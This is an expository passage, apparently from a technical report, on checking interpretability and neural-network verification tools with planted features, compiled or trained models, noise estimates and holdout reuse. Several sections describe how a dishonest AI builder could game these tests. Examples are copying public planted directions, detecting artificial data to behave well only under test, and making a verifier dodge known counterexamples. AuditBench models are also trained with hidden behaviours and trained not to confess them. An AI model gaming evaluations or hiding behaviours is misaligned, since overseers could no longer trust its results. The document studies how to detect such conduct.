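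Chanin's suspicion that Claude had tuned its design to the benchmark is plausible. The most likely problem is that the design choices suit this particular generator. For instance, the best correction factor may depend on how much the features overlap and how many fire at once. Testing on fresh activations from the same generator would not reveal this, because every batch would have the same overlap and firing rates. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the whole gain, even though Claude tried many ideas and kept the best. F1 had a standard deviation of about 0.002 across five runs of the original Matryoshka SAE, and Claude raised it by 0.09. The SAE also can't have memorised individual activations, because the generator can always supply new ones.

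A later study gives some support to the general idea of correcting an encoder's first guess. In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues, including Chanin, presented BeFOND, an SAE without a separate encoder. Over many rounds, it revises its estimate of which latents are active, and overlapping latents suppress one another. The researchers used AI tools for some of the mathematics and software. With one latent per planted feature, BeFOND reached an F1 of 0.97 and an MCC of 0.90. With 4,096 latents, its MCC stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 as the researchers reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 384, while BatchTopK's varied between 0.62 and 0.73.

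BeFOND also did better on Gemma-2-2B, though on some measures the gain was smaller than the synthetic results might suggest. At the largest size, with about 524,000 latents, single latents identified concepts with 78.9 per cent accuracy, against 77.4 per cent for the best competitor trained on the same amount of data. On RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute in a model can be changed without disturbing others, BeFOND scored 0.827 against 0.748. These comparisons did not include Claude's encoder, so they are not evidence in its favour. Together with the synthetic results, they show that an SAE which corrects its first guess can improve results on both planted data and a real model.

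The same study shows how much a comparison depends on the effort put into the alternatives. An ordinary JumpReLU SAE, which learns a firing threshold for each latent, had an F1 of 0.33 with 16,384 latents, about half of which never fired. After changes to its training, one run reached 0.85. A builder that spends days tuning its own tool but takes its competitors' settings as given can report a large advantage that comes mostly from tuning.

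### Choosing the planted data

The tester should vary the generator, because a single configuration can mislead in either direction. When Korznikov and colleagues also ran their test with all features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, compared with 43 per cent when the frequencies varied. A tester with only the easier data would have concluded that the problem was solved. But the same data were hard for BatchTopK, which found just 3 of the 3,200 features to within a cosine similarity of 0.8.

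Overlap, correlation, firing rates, the spread of strengths, the depth of the hierarchy and the number of latents are all worth varying. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied most of these and found the broad ranking stable, with Matryoshka usually ahead on the planted features and Matching Pursuit on reconstruction. But when strengths varied widely, standard SAEs, which have the lowest MCC in the table above, had the highest, and the researchers could not explain why. Each variant takes only a few changed settings and another short training run, so it makes sense to test several.

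The tester should keep some configurations hidden from the builder. SynthSAEBench-16k is public, including its planted directions and the code that made them, so a dishonest builder could copy the directions into its SAE and score perfectly. Drawing new directions from a private random seed prevents this with almost no extra work, but it does not address a builder that has tuned its design to the published settings. For that, the tester can give the builder some configurations to develop on and privately choose others with different overlap, frequencies and hierarchies. The builder then has to submit one frozen design, including the rule for choosing settings such as k, before the tester runs the private configurations. If the tester reports the scores and accepts a revised design, those configurations are no longer hidden, and the next round needs new ones.

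After the March experiment, Chanin planned a suite of varied synthetic models. A reader suggested having a second Claude search, within reasonable limits, for settings where the new designs did worse than ordinary SAEs. As with MechEvalAgent's verdicts, a reported failure would be easier to trust than a report of no failures, especially if both Claudes miss the same problems.

The tester should also include data that break the tool's assumptions. SAEs rely on the assumption that a feature is one direction with a varying strength, but a model might represent the days of the week as seven points around a circle. The tester can plant such a circle in otherwise ordinary data and see how the tool handles it. The tool may split the circle among several latents that each look like a separate feature, without warning the user that they belong together. MCC cannot grade the result because there is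 no single correct direction to match, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that evaluating SAEs on such shapes is difficult. The tester can still check whether the tool's reconstruction error or its own report gives any sign that the data do not fit its assumptions.

A builder that deliberately makes the tool wrong is harder to catch. Artificial activations have statistical regularities that real ones lack, so a tool could recognise the artificial data and behave well only during the test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made their activations more realistic by matching their average length to that of activations in one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model, but a program could still use many other properties to tell them from real ones. Tests on planted data also do not show how the tool would respond to a secret mark that the tester does not know to plant.

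### The assumption of linear features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. Its features are guaranteed to be linear directions, the situation SAEs are designed for, so an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. The argument is broadly sound, but it assumes that the synthetic data is no harder than real data in other ways. The researchers estimate that the overlap in SynthSAEBench-16k is about what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Nobody knows how many features such a model has. If it has far fewer, or if features that fire together rarely overlap, an SAE could fail the benchmark and still be useful. A failure is most informative when it persists across many configurations, or when the tester can trace it to a cause, as with the effect of overlap on Matching Pursuit.

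Success on planted features shows only that a tool can recover linear features with the frequencies, correlations and hierarchy that the tester thought to include. Someone who then uses the tool on a language model has to trust that the model's features are also mostly linear, that the synthetic data's settings resemble the model's real structure, and that the generator and scoring code have no bugs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that the most important limitation is "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to model. This may be why Claude's encoder failed on real activations at the setting that worked best on synthetic data, since nobody has identified which property of those activations caused the failure.

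Planted features also have no meaning, and no model uses them to compute anything. A tool could find every planted direction and still attach the wrong labels to a real model's latents, or identify a feature as the cause of a behaviour when the two only occur together. Testing for those errors requires a working model whose mechanism is known.

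## Testing on models whose mechanism is known

A tester who already knows how a model works can mark a tool's explanation of it right or wrong. But ordinary training produces models that nobody fully understands, so the tester has to build a model with a known mechanism or use one that human experts have already analysed. Building the model makes the correct explanation more certain, but the model is usually less like the ones people want to inspect.

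### Compiled models

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input, and two kinds of component read these numbers and add to them. Attention heads move information between tokens' positions, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) do calculations at each position separately. Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to these two kinds of component.

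This RASP program works out, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over the selected positions. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

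1. Draw the program as a graph, with one node per operation.
2. List the values that each operation could produce.
3. Translate each operation separately into an MLP or an attention head.
4. Assign these components to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Reserve separate dimensions of the model's activations for each variable, and stack the layers.
6. Write out the weights.

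For the input "x a c x", the two variables take these values:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled model has 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The first MLP writes is_x, and the attention head after it averages is_x to get frac_prevs. The architecture requires attention layers and MLPs to alternate, so the model also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end that do nothing. A tool that looks for circuits should therefore report one MLP and one attention head.

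A compiled model's mechanism is known with certainty, but the model is unrealistically tidy. Every variable has its own dimensions, and most of the weights are zero. A tool that only listed the components with nonzero weights would do well on a compiled model but be useless on an ordinary one. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

They also tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions. The program above worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. The compiled version represented each token's target position with a separate slot for every possible position, while the compressed version seemed to use a single number.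 The model still sorted correctly, but not quite in the way the program specified. A tester who still judged explanations against the program might have marked a correct one wrong.

### Models trained to hold a mechanism

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train transformers by gradient descent, as developers train ordinary models, but force them to follow a known program. They start from an earlier method, interchange intervention training, which pairs each step of the program with a component of the transformer. In each round, while the program and the transformer process a base input, the training replaces the value of one step in both with the value it would have on a second input, the source. It then penalises any difference between the two outputs.

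For example, the base input to the program above could be "x a c x" and the source input "a a x a". Replacing is_x with its values from the source gives 0, 0, 1, 0, so the program outputs 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. The transformer has to give the same output when the corresponding MLP's output is replaced with its output on the source. This trains the MLP to carry the same information as is_x.

The method never intervenes on components outside the intended circuit, so it can miss other components that affect the output. Suppose a model should compute 3x + 2, and one component does so correctly. A second component could add x to the result and a third could subtract it. These two cancel out, so the model still passes every test of the first component.

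Gupta and colleagues close the gap with a strict version that adds a penalty:

L = Σ Loss(y, output on the base with V taken from the source)

Here V is a component outside the circuit, y is the correct output for the base, and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. In the example, taking the second component's value from the source would change the output, so training pushes that component to stop depending on x. The researchers trained each main model until it passed all the interventions on a validation set, inside and outside the circuit. Components outside the circuit often still affected the output with the original method, but had little effect with the strict version.

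Even so, the circuits may not be entirely correct, as the researchers acknowledge. The penalty lets a component outside the circuit contribute a constant amount, since replacing a constant with itself changes nothing. When the researchers set such components to zero, some outputs changed, though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

Of the benchmark's 86 models, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The models' weights look much more like those of ordinary models than Tracr's do, but each model is tiny and does only one task.

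Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models to compare five methods for finding circuits, scoring each on how well it distinguished connections inside the circuit from those outside. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, scored highest. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates the effects of such interventions from gradients at several points, was statistically indistinguishable from it. A version of subnetwork probing that learns which connections to keep ranked third, close behind them. Ordinary subnetwork probing, which selects whole components, was clearly worse than ACDC (p ≈ 0.0004), and plain edge attribution patching did poorly. An earlier comparison, on circuits that people had found by hand, had shown no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

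The ranking may partly reflect how the researchers made the models. They found that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every intervention succeeded. Small gradients would put methods that rely on them at a disadvantage they might not have on an ordinary model. Before rejecting a tool that fails here, a tester should check whether small gradients caused the failure.

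### Models with planted behaviour

A tester can also plant a behaviour in a model without specifying how the model should produce it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden fault that makes a model give a particular wrong answer when a trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the input. Tools that highlight the important parts of an image often failed to reveal the trigger, even on images that contained it.

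In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) similarly gave versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning, which showed the model only good answers, or KTO, which also penalised confessions. These combinations produced 56 models.

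An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model, first using only ordinary chat and then with one extra tool at a time. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most useful tools generated varied prompts and did not look inside the model. One had a second language model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, which raised the rate to 58.0 per cent. Two others reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent.

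Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped less, and only on some models. On those trained with documents and supervised fine-tuning, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On the KTO models they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. A tool meant to steer the model toward honesty reduced overall success to 22.3 per cent, because it often produced confessions to faults the models did not have, which misled the investigator.

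An SAE did help in one case. The agent identified a model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, which surfaced latents about AI governance. But this model was one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so it may be a favourable example. The agent found the same behaviour in 14 or 15 runs with several other tools.

In another case, the model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE correctly pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent did not use this clue and asked only generic coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tester should therefore score both the tool's output and the investigator's success with it, because a poor result from the investigator could mean either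 that the tool is wrong or that the investigator overlooked what it found.

AuditBench is a weaker test of false alarms. The agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A guess that does not match the planted behaviour may also still be true, because the researchers did not remove any quirks Llama already had. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that interpretability tools can detect. A harmful tendency that emerged gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace.

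### Networks with planted counterexamples

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in some region. For example, it might prove that no change of at most ε to any pixel can alter how a network classifies an image. If x₀ is the original image and h(x) is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, the claim is

h(x) > 0 for every x within ε of x₀

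A single counterexample refutes a verifier's claim that a property holds. If nobody finds one, the claim may be true or the search may have been too weak. In a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported every instance of one benchmark as verified, but the organisers later found that these results were unsound.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses networks trained to have counterexamples that only the testers know about. One part of the training makes the network misclassify a chosen input by only a small margin. The other part trains it to classify correctly the nearby inputs found by attack programs, including those from up to 300 earlier rounds of training. The researchers then ran much stronger attacks and kept only the counterexamples that these attacks missed. The benchmark has 206 such instances across 26 networks, mixed with 260 ordinary ones so that a developer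 cannot assume that every claim is false.

Three established verifiers reported some of the false statements as proved. The errors in two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, came from a library they both used, auto_LiRPA. Its code for layers that average small patches of an image was correct only if the patches neither overlapped nor left gaps, and otherwise gave wrong results without warning. Comparing the two verifiers would often have missed this bug because they shared the faulty code. The library's developers fixed it after receiving the test cases. The third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, wrongly verified 90 per cent of the planted instances on one vision transformer and all of them on another. Its developers suspected the way it used an external solver, but nobody established the cause.

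The benchmark can still miss serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by making them consider too small a range of values. On four networks, they had to shrink the range by 26 to 50 per cent before either verifier accepted any false claim. The planted counterexamples lie near the edge of the range, so a much smaller cut would have excluded them. With smaller cuts, the verifiers probably still ran out of time before completing a proof, so they made no claim that could expose the bug.

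AI-written verifiers are now tested this way too. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that vibecheck, which two researchers created with Claude Code in two months, came second of 13 tools. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164. Vibecheck is not in the list of tools with incorrect results. The competition included a version of SoundnessBench and a set called SAT ReLU, whose networks encode 100 logical formulas, half with a solution and half without. Because these answers are known, SAT ReLU can expose verifiers that reject true claims as well as verifiers that accept false ones.

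Vibecheck's record is good evidence that its builder was not grossly careless, but it does not prove that the tool is sound. When tools disagreed, the organisers counted a claim as false only if one of the tools supplied a valid counterexample. If a tool falsely verified an instance and no competitor found a counterexample, the error may have gone uncounted. The organisers plan to explore using known answers as ground truth in future competitions.

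The answers were also partly public. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench had a counterexample. A builder who knows this can make its verifier recognise the benchmark and answer "unknown", which scores zero, to avoid an incorrect answer, which loses 150 points. Nothing suggests that vibecheck does this, but a tester who distrusts the builder should train new networks and keep the counterexamples private.

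### Real models that experts have explained

Researchers have published explanations of some natural models, and a tester can check whether a tool reproduces them. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. They took six tasks from earlier research, on models ranging from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-7B, gave the agent the components of each circuit, and asked it to explain what each component did. The agent could inspect attention patterns, see which words an intermediate result favoured, and replace a component's output with its output on another input. After each set of experiments, it proposed three to five hypotheses and designed further experiments to test them. A second step grouped components that seemed to do the same job, and GPT-5 judged which of the published descriptions each explanation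 matched.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component. Its results looked competitive with the experts', although it did not consistently match them. But a simpler system, in which Claude explained a fixed set of results in one pass, scored about as well. Haklay and colleagues point out that scoring only the final explanation gives the agent no credit for testing its ideas on new examples.

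The experts' answers were also less reliable than an answer key should be. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. The label may describe the head's behaviour on the original task, but a tool that gave a different label would not necessarily be wrong. Haklay and colleagues had similar doubts about several heads in a task that requires tracking which object is in which box.

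Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When asked about the IOI circuit without access to experiments, it listed individual heads and their published roles. The memorisation was easy to miss during the evaluation because Claude did not mention recognising the task, usually avoided the original paper's terminology, and still made mistakes. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of prior knowledge of the circuit. On other tasks, Claude could often guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone.

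The researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled copies to find out how much the experiments mattered. Performance fell sharply once the shuffled part exceeded 70 per cent, so Claude was not relying on memory alone. Performance changed little below that level, either because Claude used memory to make up for the lost information or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise. A tester can at least ask the builder's model for the answer before giving it any evidence, and discount the tasks it gets right.

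Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no expert answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they separately exchange the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and the weights that determine what it writes (OV). They then measure how much each exchange changes the model's next-token probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance between two heads is

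d = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

In a good grouping, heads are close to others in their group and far from the rest. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1. On five tasks, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. On four of the five tasks, groupings that scored higher tended to agree more with the experts' groupings.

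The exchange test is useful for choosing between runs, but it checks only which heads belong together. An agent could group the heads correctly and then describe the group wrongly. The experts scored only 0.02 on one task, so it is also unclear how high a correct grouping should score.

### Whether the results carry over

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common methods of brain research to a simulated chip that ran three video games. When they disabled transistors one at a time, some turned out to be necessary for only one game. A researcher who did not know how the chip worked might have concluded that the transistors necessary only for Donkey Kong were specialised for it. The experiment was sound and the effect was real, but that conclusion would have been wrong, because each transistor performs a simple operation that the game happened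 to need. Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods of analysis on systems that are already understood before trusting them on brains.

In an online discussion of that proposal, one of InterpBench's creators argued that it reduces the many doubts about interpretability to the single problem of making a realistic enough test model. Another researcher supported the approach but pointed out that nobody knows whether a realistically trained model has learned the intended mechanism, and that forcing the mechanism on the model may make it unrealistic. Researchers therefore can't simply try to raise a score on InterpBench as they would on a test of general knowledge.

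Tracr's sorting model illustrates the dilemma, since a little training made its answer key unreliable. The evidence so far also suggests that a tool's performance depends heavily on how researchers make the model it is tested on. In AuditBench, changing the training method turned helpful tools into harmful ones, even with the same base model and planted behaviours. In Khan and colleagues' work, the language model that was best at identifying tasks on artificial circuits did badly on a natural one. Success on one kind of artificial model is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work on natural models, and success on several kinds is better evidence.

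### What must still be trusted

After a tool passes a test on a compiled model, the tester still has to trust the compiler and assume that the tool's success did not depend on the model's tidy structure. With InterpBench, the tester has to trust that the interventions during training covered everything the model might do. With AuditBench, the tester has to trust the language model that judged the guesses and assume that the planted behaviours resemble natural ones. Anyone can confirm SoundnessBench's counterexamples by running the network on them, but they cover only some types of network and only bugs large enough to produce a false proof. With published explanations, the tester has to trust the experts and assume that the builder did not know their answers.

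As with planted features, the tester can make new test models and keep them from the builder. Compiling a new RASP program takes little compute, and Gupta et al. and Zhou et al. have released their training code. But a dishonest builder could make a tool that recognises many test models as easily as it recognises artificial activations. Tracr models are full of zeros, and every AuditBench model runs with an instruction that it is PRISM-4, an invented AI system.

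## Testing the tests: noise, controls, repeated tuning and seeded faults

A high score means little if a broken tool would have scored almost as well, or if the same tool would score differently on the next run. A tester can check for both problems before relying on a score.

### Noise in the scores

Researchers often judge SAEs for real language models with SAEBench, the set of tests on which Chanin could not tell Claude's changes from noise. In May 2026, Chanin measured that noise for *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by running six of the tests five times each on one fixed SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Only the random seed changed, so any spread in the scores came from the tests.

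One of the six, autointerp, measures how well words can describe what a latent responds to. A language model reads texts on which the latent fires and writes a description, and a second model uses the description to predict whether the latent will fire on other texts. Another, spurious correlation removal (SCR), tests whether an SAE isolates a concept well enough to delete it. It takes a classifier trained on biased data, such as biographies in which every doctor is male, removes the N latents most associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Over the five runs, the standard deviation was 0.004 for autointerp and 0.022 for SCR with N = 500.

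If a single score has standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation √2 σ. Five runs give only a rough estimate s of σ, so Chanin used a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom instead of a normal distribution. For two SAEs scored once each, the smallest reliable difference at 95 per cent confidence is

Δ = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

This gives 0.016 for autointerp and 0.086 for SCR with N = 500, about a quarter of the average SCR score. Averaging five runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to 1.46 s by Chanin's formula, or 0.032 for SCR. The audit's text gives the multiplier as roughly 1.0, which doesn't follow from the formula. The noise also varies between SAEs. On one for GPT-2 small, the same SCR test had a standard deviation of 0.060, so the threshold would be 0.24, more than the average score of 0.222. Measuring the noise on the tool under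 test is therefore safer than borrowing a published figure.

Training an SAE involves randomness too. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and on several tests each training seed produced a different winner. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only 7 of 34 scores, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. If an AI builder submits one trained SAE as proof that its design is better, the tester should retrain both the design and its competitor several times.

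Retraining also helps to judge individual latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a latent from one SAE had a close counterpart in about 75 per cent of the others. Many latents recurred almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Removing some of the stable latents damaged reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But the unstable latents as a group covered much the same part of activation space in every run, and the SAEs divided it up differently, so a latent that fails to recur is not necessarily an error.

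### Scores that fall as the tool improves

A test can have little noise and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. With N = 500, scores on both SCR and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) fell as training went on. TPP removes the latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession and checks whether this degrades that classifier more than those for other professions. Judged by these scores, an untrained SAE would be better than a trained one. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at N = 10, the standard setting.

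That alone doesn't prove the tests invalid, since longer training might make an SAE worse at one particular job. Planted features provide a more direct check. Chanin built versions of SCR and TPP for SynthSAEBench and ran them on 35 SAEs. With N = 500, SCR had a rank correlation of −0.64 with MCC, so SAEs that recovered the planted directions better tended to score worse. A builder that optimised this score would probably make its tool worse. With N = 10, TPP had almost no correlation with MCC (−0.03).

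With N = 10, SCR also ranked the perfect SAE, made from the planted directions, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A perfect tool is a useful control because a test that ranks it below ordinary tools must be measuring something other than quality.

Bad SAEs are easy to build for a real language model, though nobody can build a perfect one. Chanin made two from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One had random weights and a firing threshold that kept the usual number of latents active. The other had a shuffled decoder, so each latent fired on the same inputs as before but had another latent's direction. The table gives their scores on a shortened version of SAEBench. Sparse probing and sae-probes both measure how well a few latents identify a concept.

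| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three tests depend only on when latents fire, so shuffling the directions didn't change their scores. An SAE that passed all three could still be useless for steering. Random weights lowered every score, but someone who saw only the 0.744 for sparse probing might think the SAE was weak yet meaningful. A report should therefore give the random tool's score beside the real tool's.

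SCR and TPP did well on these two controls but badly against planted features. A test that detects a thoroughly broken tool may therefore still rank working tools in the wrong order. Chanin recommends dropping both tests. The most reliable test in the audit was sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets compared with 5 in ordinary sparse probing, but even it was not very good at distinguishing similar SAEs.

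### Random networks as negative controls

The tester can also run the unchanged tool on a model with randomised weights. If the tool reports a deception circuit there, a similar report about a trained model is weak evidence that the circuit exists.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made this kind of test well known. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier's decision. The researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. Maps based on plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular variant, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier. Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge them, since those from another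 method, integrated gradients, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers.

They also trained classifiers on shuffled labels. If an explanation of a medical scan stays the same when the classifier is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

However, a tool can fail such a control because of the test data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images with more than one object, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, highlighting the right object for the trained model and producing a visibly different map for a random one. When an image has a single object on a plain background, a good map and a bad one may both highlight that object. Before rejecting a tool, the tester should check that the right answer for the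 trained model differs from the right answer for the random one.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and measured how well the descriptions predicted when each latent fired. On the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones. Scores dropped to near chance only when the researchers replaced each token's usual vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

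This seems to happen because a random network still treats each token consistently, so an SAE can find latents that fire on a single word, and these are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. In the random copies, latents tended to respond to one or a few. In the trained models, the variety increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. The usual score did not show this difference between the SAEs.

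*SAEBench* (2025), the paper that introduced the test set, reports a similar comparison on Pythia-1B. SAEs for the trained model did much better than those for the random model on most tests that use labelled concepts, especially sparse probing and SCR, but worse on TPP. Part of the gap comes from the models themselves. Classifiers that read the activations directly, without an SAE, were right 94 per cent of the time on the trained model and 84 per cent on the random one.

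Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE. In their most successful version, each latent's direction started at random and had to stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 on autointerp and 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. The researchers present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. But the restriction still leaves room to learn, because a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can end up with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it. When the researchers froze the directions completely, RAVEL scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Chanin's fully random SAE also lost about 0.1 on autointerp. These tests can therefore separate a trained SAE from a thoroughly random one, though by an uncomfortably small margin. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders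 with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that an untrained SAE scored higher than trained ones on another measure, CKNNA.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes routine comparison with randomised networks, but calls this a low bar. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

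### The best of many attempts

An AI builder that tries many designs and keeps the best one runs into the same problem. Suppose it makes 100 equally good tools and scores each once, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.022, as for SCR with N = 500. The probability that all 100 scores lie less than x standard deviations above the true value is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability for a single score. The average height of the best score, in standard deviations, is therefore

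∫ x · 100 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹⁹ dx ≈ 2.51

where φ is the normal density. Multiplying by 0.022 gives 0.055. The winner will appear about 0.055 better than average although all the tools are equally good. With 2,500 tools, the figure rises to about 0.077.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions also makes the thresholds for reliable differences too lenient. If the true standard deviation is 0.022, a single tool has a 0.3 per cent chance of outscoring an equally good competitor by at least 0.086, but the highest-scoring of 100 such tools has a chance of about 10 per cent. A builder's report should therefore state how many versions the builder tried, and the tester should check that number against the logs.

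The simplest remedy is to score the winning design again on a held-out test that played no part in choosing it. In the example, the design's expected advantage then falls to zero. Rerunning the old test with a new seed removes any advantage from a lucky seed, but the design may still suit the old data unusually well, so new data are better.

A held-out test wears out if the builder keeps learning its results. Suppose the tester scores k tools, all fixed in advance, on n independent cases that each tool passes or fails. By Hoeffding's inequality, with at least 95 per cent confidence, every measured failure rate is within

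ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

of the true one. With 10,000 cases, ε is 1.4 percentage points for one tool and 2.0 for 100. But if the builder sees each result before designing the next tool, the later designs depend on the test cases and the formula no longer applies. Even if the tester reveals only "pass" or "fail" each time, the sequence of answers could lead to any of about 2¹⁰⁰ designs. Putting that number in place of k raises ε to 6.0 points. This is a worst case, and few builders would exploit the answers so efficiently, but it is a good reason to limit the number of attempts and to withhold exact scores.

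*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) develops the theory for people who choose each analysis after seeing earlier results. A practical method from the same line of work is Thresholdout, described in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The builder has its own development data, and the tester keeps a private holdout set and a budget B. For each tool the builder submits, the tester does the following:

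1. Score the tool on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the tester adds random noise, return the development score.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout score with random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
4. Stop when the budget reaches zero.

A builder that has not overfitted learns little about the holdout, because it mostly gets back scores it could have computed itself. If it has overfitted, it finds out, but this uses up some of its budget. The noise limits how much any single holdout case can influence the answers. In differential privacy terms, that influence is at most 2B/(σn), where B is the budget, σ sets the amount of noise and n is the size of the holdout, so doubling the holdout halves the bound. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives explicit confidence bounds for the method. These guarantees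 cover only new cases of the same kind as the holdout, not a tool's failures on other kinds of input.

### AlphaEvolve's search for better probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search of this kind and how the researchers handled noise. The probes are small classifiers that use a language model's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers started with an attention probe, which weighs the tokens of a prompt and combines them into one score. They then used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs so far, to try about 2,500 designs.

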